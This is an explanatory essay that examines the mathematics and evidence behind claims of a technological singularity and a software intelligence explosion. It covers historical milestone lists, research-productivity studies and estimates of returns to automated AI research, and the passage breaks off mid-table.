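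Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that computing had room to grow in the twentieth century, but the feedback loop doesn't guarantee a fifth. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) objected that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. That limit is hard to predict, as his own forecasts show. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at a third of the population within ten years, but well over half of the world is now online.

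Kurzweil's best evidence is a series of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth is a straight line, his points bend upward.

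This acceleration is real and measurable, but it has a narrow base. In an earlier review, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) pointed out that Kurzweil found double exponentials only when he divided performance by price. Performance rose while cost fell, and Modis thought both followed S-curves. The ratio of two S-curves can bend upward for a while, but it can also grow more slowly than an exponential.

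Kurzweil extended the pattern to technology as a whole, claiming that its rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. That figure counts each whole decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years. Both figures depend on a unit of "progress" that nobody has defined as clearly as calculations per second.

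### What Kurzweil said about infinity

Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for a period of change so fast that it would break the continuity of human history. He wrote in the same essay that growth rates would remain finite, although critics often take him to have predicted infinite growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he acknowledged that the equation with p above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejected it because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He thought the data matched a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but has a finite value at every date.

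His popular writing makes the mistake easy to make. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the same book, predicts twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014 and the same again in the next seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to another book, continues the sequence and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If each twenty years' worth of progress took half as long as the one before, the periods would add up to 28 years and the sequence would end in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to have a limit.

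### Milestones from the first stars to the internet

Kurzweil also published charts of the time between great events, from the origin of life to the computer. One of them used a list of 27 milestones by Modis. The list starts with the first stars, ten billion years ago, and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to about 1995. The physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list in Moscow. The last part of Panov's list appears below, with each range of dates replaced by its midpoint.

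| Panov's transition | Date | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced hunting tools and art | 38,000 BC | 29,500 |
| Farming | 8500 BC | 5,000 |
| Cities and writing | 3500 BC | 2,850 |
| Iron, empires and new philosophies | 650 BC | 1,165 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 515 | 985 |
| Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 335 |
| Steam and electricity | 1835 | 115 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 41 |

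The 41 years in the last row end with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2022) observes that the milestones after about 40,000 BC mostly mark technological breakthroughs. The earlier ones are events such as the Cambrian explosion and the extinction of the dinosaurs, so most of the chart's length is unrelated to technology.

Panov calculated that each gap between transitions was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum, like the doublings in Solomonoff's series. At that rate, the three gaps after the 41-year one would last about 15, 6 and 2 years, and infinitely many transitions would have happened by about 2016. Panov's own calculation, which used the whole list, put the singularity in 2004.

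Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed both lists. He first turned each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by its length, so a gap of 100 years became 0.01 transitions a year. He then fitted the curve

y = C/(t* − t)^b

where y is the rate, t* is the singularity date and C and b are constants. He chose the value of t* that gave the best fit.

| List | C | b | Singularity date |
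|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 |

In both cases the curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rate. Because b is almost exactly 1, the rate follows the basic growth equation with p = 2, the value that von Foerster and Kremer found for population. Korotayev therefore concluded that the acceleration in Kurzweil's chart is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil had called it exponential.

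The equation fitted to Modis's list of milestones, which ends in 1995, predicts the next four in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Nobody fixed in advance what counts as a milestone, so one person could count advances in AI as some of these, another could say that nothing since 1995 is comparable to the invention of farming, and neither could be proved wrong.

### How selection can produce a straight line

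The blogger deepfreeze9 (2006) argued that people who compile such lists feel obliged to bring them up to the present and tend to think recent events matter more than distant ones. A list that covers billions of years but includes the telephone has to divide recent time much more finely than ancient time.

A made-up example shows what this habit does to the curve. Suppose a historian includes three events for every power of ten in age. The events might be 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years old. The wait from each event to the next is 54 per cent of the event's age, so the rate of events is 1.87 divided by age. The points form a perfectly straight line on a log-log plot, and the curve reaches infinity on the day the historian makes the list. This result comes entirely from how the historian chose the events, yet b is exactly 1, and C, at 1.87, is close to both of Korotayev's values.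 Modis's list has a little under three milestones for every power of ten.

The excellent fit is less impressive than it looks because, as Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, doubling or halving a value barely moves its point on such a chart. In Modis's list, the wait for the next milestone varies from 34 to 75 per cent of the time left before 2029. That twofold variation almost disappears on axes that cover about eight powers of ten.

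Kurzweil's chart also stopped about thirty years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended its line to that year and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied that the line can't be extended, because the time axis measures how long ago things happened and so can't show the future. He said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity in 1800.

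Korotayev avoids that problem by estimating the end date from the data, but the estimate depends heavily on the last few gaps. Putting Panov's 41-year gap after 1950 into the simple hyperbola with C = 1.886 gives a singularity 77 years after 1950, in 2027. If Panov had ended his list with the personal computer, in about 1981, the same calculation would have given 2008.

The choice of events can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Farming came thousands of years before cities, while the steam engine and the transistor were less than 250 years apart, and no fair choice of events would make the earlier gaps shorter than the later ones. Selection bias undermines the exact exponent and the date, but not the broad conclusion that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age.

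### Are the lists independent?

Korotayev answers the charge of selection by arguing that Modis and Panov worked separately and got nearly the same curve. Modis was in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's work, and the versions of their lists that Korotayev compared had no sources in common. The lists differ so much that only one milestone, the origin of life, has nearly the same name and date in both. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw how closely the fitted equations agreed.

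The small overlap between the two lists makes it unlikely that one man copied the other. The lists could still share a bias, because both men set out to cover billions of years and end in their own time. The small overlap even helps the sceptics, because if different events give the same curve, the curve may come from how people space events along a timeline. Korotayev could reply that the two lists are different samples of one real acceleration. Settling the matter would require a rule for picking milestones that doesn't depend on how recent they are.

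Modis's list isn't a single independent source either. He built it from fourteen sets of milestones and later admitted that two were not independent of the rest. He supplied the dates for one himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Another set came from a biology professor's class assignment. According to Modis, Kurzweil then counted the average of thirteen of the sets as a fifteenth source.

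The milestones may also be linked to population. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin in which the world's population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's transitions and the next, while the time between transitions shrank by about the same factor. If that holds, the milestones and the population figures reflect a single process, as Kremer's model would suggest. That process would explain the hyperbolic milestone curve, but the curve would no longer be separate evidence for a coming singularity, and population stopped following its own hyperbola decades ago.

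Neither Korotayev nor Modis expects an explosion. Korotayev reads the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows, and thinks the slowdown had begun by the 1970s. Modis calculated that if the old pattern continued, 2025 would contain more milestones than the twentieth century. His list has three for that century, counting the one he dates to 1900, so 2025 would have needed at least four, and it is hard to name four events that year on the scale of electricity, nuclear energy or the internet.

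### Counting the research behind each advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, replaced milestones with a ratio. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they get by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In other words,

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

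If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and years later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

In the best-known case, Moore's law, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper. At that rate, productivity halves every ten years.

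Bloom and colleagues also studied crops and medicine. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, they compared yield growth with research effort and found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year. It fell at a similar rate in medicine, where they measured progress by years of life saved from cancer and heart disease.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the American economy as a whole by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Conversable Economist (2020) notes that the number of researchers has multiplied while the growth rate has moved up and down by small amounts. A follow-up study by Philipp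 Boeing and Paul Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity.

### Does a percentage measure research fairly?

The result depends on counting progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. It is not surprising that this takes more researchers. There are 18 times as many as in the early 1970s, so each one adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did then.

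Jones's equation from Kremer's model, dA/dt = gNA^φ, separates the two claims. Here A is chip density and N is the number of researchers. When φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as technology advances, but less as a percentage. Under Moore's law, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, φ is about 0.8. Each researcher therefore added far more chip density than before, but research productivity, which economists define as percentage growth per researcher, fell 18-fold.

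Roodman cites an estimate of −2.1 for φ in the economy as a whole. At that value, a 41-fold fall in research productivity corresponds to only about a threefold rise in total factor productivity. Research productivity in chips fell at a similar percentage rate, but chips improved by a factor of millions. Objections to the exponential standard are therefore strong for chips and much weaker for the whole economy, where extra researchers seem to have added less even in absolute terms.

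Research effort is also hard to measure. Spending on formal research leaves out the mechanics and farmers who made many earlier improvements, so some of the apparent rise in effort may reflect work that moved into laboratories. Studies of particular crops or chips also follow technologies as they age, and researchers may be more productive in newer fields. Economy-wide figures include those newer fields and still show research productivity falling, but they rely on total factor productivity, a rough measure that can miss improvements in quality.

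### How both sides can describe the same curve

Kurzweil looks at the output of research, and Bloom and colleagues also look at the inputs. In the Moore's law example below, the number of researchers in the early 1970s is set to 1. Doubling every two years means growing at about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| Period | Growth in chip density per year | Researchers | Growth per unit of research |
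|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 35% | 1 | 35% |
| Mid-2010s | 35% | 18 | 1.9% |

Chip density grew exponentially at a steady rate for forty years, but the falling returns are visible only when researchers are counted too. According to Bloom and colleagues, exponential growth came from large increases in research effort that offset declining research productivity.

Kurzweil's own equations also produce faster-than-exponential growth only because investment rises. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by the resources spent on computing. If those resources stay constant, knowledge grows exponentially (p = 1). Kurzweil gets the second exponential by having the resources grow exponentially as well.

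Kurzweil and Bloom's group disagree about φ, which Kurzweil's equation sets to 1. If φ is below 1, research effort that grows at a steady rate can only keep the growth rate level, and the growth rate rises for long only if effort grows faster and faster. If φ were also 0.8 for Kurzweil's price series, research effort would have had to end up growing three times as fast as before to cut the doubling time from three years to one, as his data show. Computing prices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they don't measure research effort.

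### If research effort stops growing

Under Kurzweil's equation, a fixed number of researchers would keep technology growing at its current percentage rate. The Moore's law figures imply that their progress would continue but slow down. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more work than the last and the first takes a fixed team two years, the tenth takes six and a half years. All ten doublings take 39 years, compared with 20 if the team grows enough to complete each one in two years.

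Growth in the wider economy would be more sensitive. With φ at −2.1, a further 25 per cent rise in total factor productivity would halve its growth rate. Starting from growth of 1 per cent a year, that rise would take about 32 years.

The economy has to double its research effort about every 13 years to avoid the slowdown. Countries have increased it greatly by educating more people and moving more of them into research, but neither can go on for ever. If 1 per cent of a fixed workforce did research today, doubling that share every 13 years would put the entire workforce into research in about 86 years. Machines that could do research would remove this limit on the number of researchers, but each advance could still be harder than the last.

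## Could automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Software that does research could add researchers far faster than universities can train them. Progress would speed up only if the growing workforce more than made up for the rising difficulty of each advance. Most recent models of AI progress represent both effects with the idea production function that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### Jones's idea production function

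In full, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out". Ord explains that Jones keeps λ at or below 1 and β above 0. The version Kremer borrowed has λ = 1, and its φ equals 1−β, so Roodman's figure of −2.1 for φ corresponds to a β of 3.1.

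Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). For a given research force, each doubling of technology therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β.

With a fixed number of researchers, δL^λ is a constant, k, and Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1−β. Since β is above 0, p is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. If β is 1, for example, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

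Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing workforce. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at (λ/β)n, the general form of Kremer's n/(1−φ). Above that rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra researchers can compensate, so growth slows; below it, the extra researchers more than compensate, so growth speeds up. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort.

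### When software supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. The number of researchers is then the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run:

L = CA

C is the amount of computing power, usually called compute. A is now the efficiency of the software, measured by how many researchers each unit of compute can support. If better software halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Substituting CA for L gives

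dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this is the basic growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also cuts the growth from a given amount of research by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r and p are both above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, even though the AI systems keep improving their successors.

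Assuming fixed compute is reasonable over a short period. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use improved software for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They call acceleration from software alone a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Ord thinks this name is misleading for a model in which A measures efficiency, because the number of AI researchers explodes but their intelligence doesn't change. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably change little. The equation L = CA therefore applies only once AI systems can match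 human researchers.

At that point the workforce could already be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

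### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The formula above also gives p = 1.39, but the two match only because β is almost exactly 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level.

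| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Increase in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |

The total comes from the same kind of series as Solomonoff's, cut off after nine terms:

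4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the growth rate has risen more than tenfold, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the acceleration brings this 512-fold improvement forward by about two years. If r stayed at 1.39 after that, all the remaining doublings would together take less than two months, and the modeled improvement would become infinite. Chan and colleagues don't expect that, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

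The calculation starts from the pace human researchers have achieved with AI's help, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of automated researchers first join them. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which could slow or prevent the acceleration.

### Why λ is above 1

A λ of 1.40 exceeds Jones's limit of 1 and means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This could happen if researchers made one another more productive, but Ho and Whitfill call such a value unrealistic and attribute it to the data. When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but provide almost no information about either exponent alone. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 would fit equally well, and r would still be 1.39. Ho and Whitfill hope that they can still estimate r reasonably well from data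 too weak to separate the exponents.

Only r determines whether growth accelerates, but λ also affects how fast it accelerates. The table below repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with the same r and the same first doubling, but with smaller values of λ.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings for a tenfold speed-up | Time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 9 | 17 |
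| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 24 | 44 |

With λ at Jones's upper limit of 1, the speed-up takes about six months longer. If researchers get in each other's way much more, it takes almost four years, and software efficiency has to double 24 times, to 17 million times its starting level. A limit on efficiency is much more likely to prevent 24 doublings than nine. There is still a case for some acceleration despite the doubts about λ, but the figure of 17 months depends on λ's value.

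### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1 give an r of about 0.3.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and describes three others. Linear regression finds the values of λ and β that best match changes in technology to changes in effort. Maximum likelihood uses a model with random shocks and finds the values that make the observed history most probable. It works best with a long data series. Bayesian inference starts from a range of plausible values and updates it, which helps when data are scarce.

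Chess provides unusually good data because Stockfish, an open-source chess program, was updated often between 2013 and 2024, and later versions could match an older version's strength with less computation. This let Erdil and colleagues track its efficiency over time, including a jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. They estimate r for chess at 0.83, below the threshold for acceleration. They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of constraints.

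Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers in each field. They had only an average growth rate for progress, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the rate of improvement in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs. It puts this ratio, r, between about 1 and 4 and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the compute needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Its central estimate of r is 1.07, which means that each doubling of research makes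 AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace.

| Area of software | Source | Range for r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logical formulas | Erdil and colleagues | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 to 3.10 |
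| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for running AI models cover 95 per cent of the probability, and the others cover 90 per cent. Only two of the nine ranges are entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues give no single range for their value of 1.39, which is an average across three fields with different ranges.

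Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. In 56 per cent of them, r exceeded 1. Fewer, 49 per cent, led to an explosion, because the model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

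### What counts as research effort?

Ho and Whitfill took another approach, using OpenAI data from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, or about 1.6 doublings. The company's spending on compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. Ho and Whitfill gave compute about two-thirds of the weight because it makes up about that share of the research budget. Total research effort then doubled about 1.7 times a year, slightly more often than efficiency did, so r comes to 0.96.

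If staff were the only input, the same data would give an r of about 1.3, so the choice of input decides whether r is above or below the threshold of 1. This choice matters a great deal for a software-driven explosion because compute would be fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments depend on compute as heavily as its share of the budget implies, the effective r falls to about a third of each estimate, which puts them all below 1.

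It is also hard to decide which research to count as part of a field. Language models use residual connections, which pass information past layers of a neural network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language leaves that work out, but counting all of computer vision would include many papers that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader measure, including universities, would show research effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

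Erdil and colleagues often find no measure of research effort that makes the model fit significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research has no effect on progress. Nobody believes that, so the result shows how little the data can reveal about the strength of the effect. An estimate of r from such data depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

### Do past estimates apply to automated research?

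Human researchers improved AI software while compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may count gains that depended on larger computers as software gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. If automated researchers had a fixed amount of compute, they might find fewer such gains, and r would be lower than in the past.

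Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and ignore later training and better software tools. They also count researchers without accounting for differences in ability. Tadepalli objects that in Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a leading AI scientist. If some discoveries need exceptional ability, more capable AI systems could add more to research than a head count suggests. But progress in intelligence may have been much slower than progress in efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence were the right measure. Ho and Whitfill think the net effect is unclear.

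Most of the estimates also use the compute needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends directly on the compute needed to run one. If more efficient training instead produces a more capable model, L = CA holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to that capability, an assumption Chan and colleagues call questionable.

Applying Jones's equation to a sudden, very large increase in researchers is a bigger leap. He designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, but automated research could multiply the workforce by thousands within a few years. For any λ above 0, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in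 five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which existing software limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

These problems bias estimates of r in different directions, so correcting only one could make the estimate less accurate. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Such experiments would separate the effect of compute from that of researchers, which historical data cannot do when both grow together.

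### Linking several feedback loops

Automated researchers could also improve chips, robots and other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models AI as one part of a network of technologies in which progress in each can help the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The paper also works out the conditions under which automated research labour and economic output would become infinite in finite time.

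A simpler model shows why linking loops makes such growth easier. Suppose that automated labour is the product of software efficiency, A, and hardware efficiency, H:

L = AH

Suppose also that the same researchers improve both, and that λ is 1. Let x be all the research they have done so far. Once that total is large, each further doubling of x gives r_A doublings of software efficiency and r_H doublings of hardware efficiency. Labour, which sets the speed at which x grows, doubles r_A + r_H times. The total therefore follows the basic growth equation:

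dx/dt = kx^p, with p = r_A + r_H

Suppose r is 0.6 for both software and hardware. Either loop alone would slow down, but together they give p = 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. If r for AI software were 0.83, as in chess, hardware research would need an r of just 0.17 to reach the threshold. Chip density has had an r of about 5, although that figure measures the number of transistors rather than the research they can support.

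*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility of a further feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more compute and data, which improve AI and raise output again. Roodman's model of the whole economy has a similar loop, with output reinvested in every input.

But the additional loops are slower. New software can be used the same day, while a better chip has to be made in a factory first, and higher output has to be saved and then invested in equipment. So an r below 1 in software research doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth in the wider economy, but that growth would take longer to build up than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example.

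### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. They expect AI systems to improve themselves at an accelerating rate until the systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that rapid growth would then continue for long enough to reach that level.

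Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck could hold back the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any method of improvement. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He concludes that defenders of the claim have not met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is physically impossible.

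The evidence that ideas get harder to find is extensive. Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites falling research productivity in chips. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

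Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of this because in Jones's equation, ideas already get harder to find with each advance, and growth still accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough. In the case above with λ = 1 and r = 1.39, after twelve doublings, a fixed number of researchers would produce about 1/400 of the percentage growth they produced initially. But there would be about 4,100 times as many researchers, so software would improve roughly ten times as fast. Thorstad himself says in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. His examples therefore show that β is above 0, but an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β.

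In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. In one example, effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty falls in inverse proportion to it, so p = 2 and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom justifies the falling difficulty by assuming that computing power has kept doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that research effort on chips rose steeply. But if λ is 1, the chip data give a β of about 0.2, so accounting for the extra effort lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8.

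Thorstad's conclusion that Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth depends on his further claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought linear improvements at best. Chess ratings are a weak example, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, but the other examples don't depend on that scale.

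Jones's equation can include this objection. Suppose that the effective research workforce grows as A^c, where c is below 1 if better technology adds less than proportionally to research ability. Then

p = 1 + cλ − β

and growth is hyperbolic only if c is above 1/r. With r at 1.39, c has to be above 0.72. With the chip figure of about 5, it only has to be above 0.2. If research ability rose only with the logarithm of A, as linear gains from exponential increases would suggest, growth would eventually slow down however large r was.

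Greater efficiency can also add researchers without making any of them more intelligent. If AI can already do the work of a human researcher and A measures the efficiency of running it, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, so c is exactly 1. Thorstad's point about intelligence is therefore a weak objection to an explosion in research labour. It is a stronger objection to the further claim that this labour would produce machines far more intelligent than people, because the extra researchers might keep finding ways to run AI more efficiently without discovering how to make it much smarter.

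David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent system would be at least proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. He points to the gap between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Measurements of r are better evidence because they cover years of research, but most of their ranges include values below 1.

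Larger claims need more evidence. The tenfold speed-up described by Chan and colleagues requires r to stay above 1 while efficiency rises about 500-fold, an increase that would take less than four years at today's pace. The claim Thorstad disputes involves a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which could require the acceleration to last much longer. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible before r falls below 1.

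## Would scarce inputs and unautomated tasks stop the explosion?

Research and production both need several inputs. Automated researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a fully automated factory still needs electricity. The harder it is to replace a scarce input with others, the more it can hold back the rest. Economists measure how easily inputs can replace one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

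### How easily one input can replace another

When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1 per cent, firms change the ratio of the amounts they use by σ per cent. A bakery can't replace flour with extra bakers at any price, so σ between flour and bakers is close to 0. If σ is 1 and machines become 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 10 per cent more of them relative to labour, and the share of spending on machines stays the same. If σ is 0.5, firms use only about 5 per cent more, and the share shrinks. If σ is above 1, the share grows.

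The standard formula for combining equally weighted tasks into output, Y, is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)

where Y_i is the amount of task i. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so 1/Y is the average of 1/Y_i. Take an economy with 100 tasks, each at a level of 1, so that Y is also 1. Now let machines become infinitely productive at 90 of them. Those 90 contribute zero to the average and the other ten still contribute 1 each, which gives 10/100, or 0.1. Output is therefore 10. If machines become infinitely productive at 99 tasks, the average is 0.01 and output is 100.

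Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general version. If a share s of spending goes on tasks that become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending on those tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
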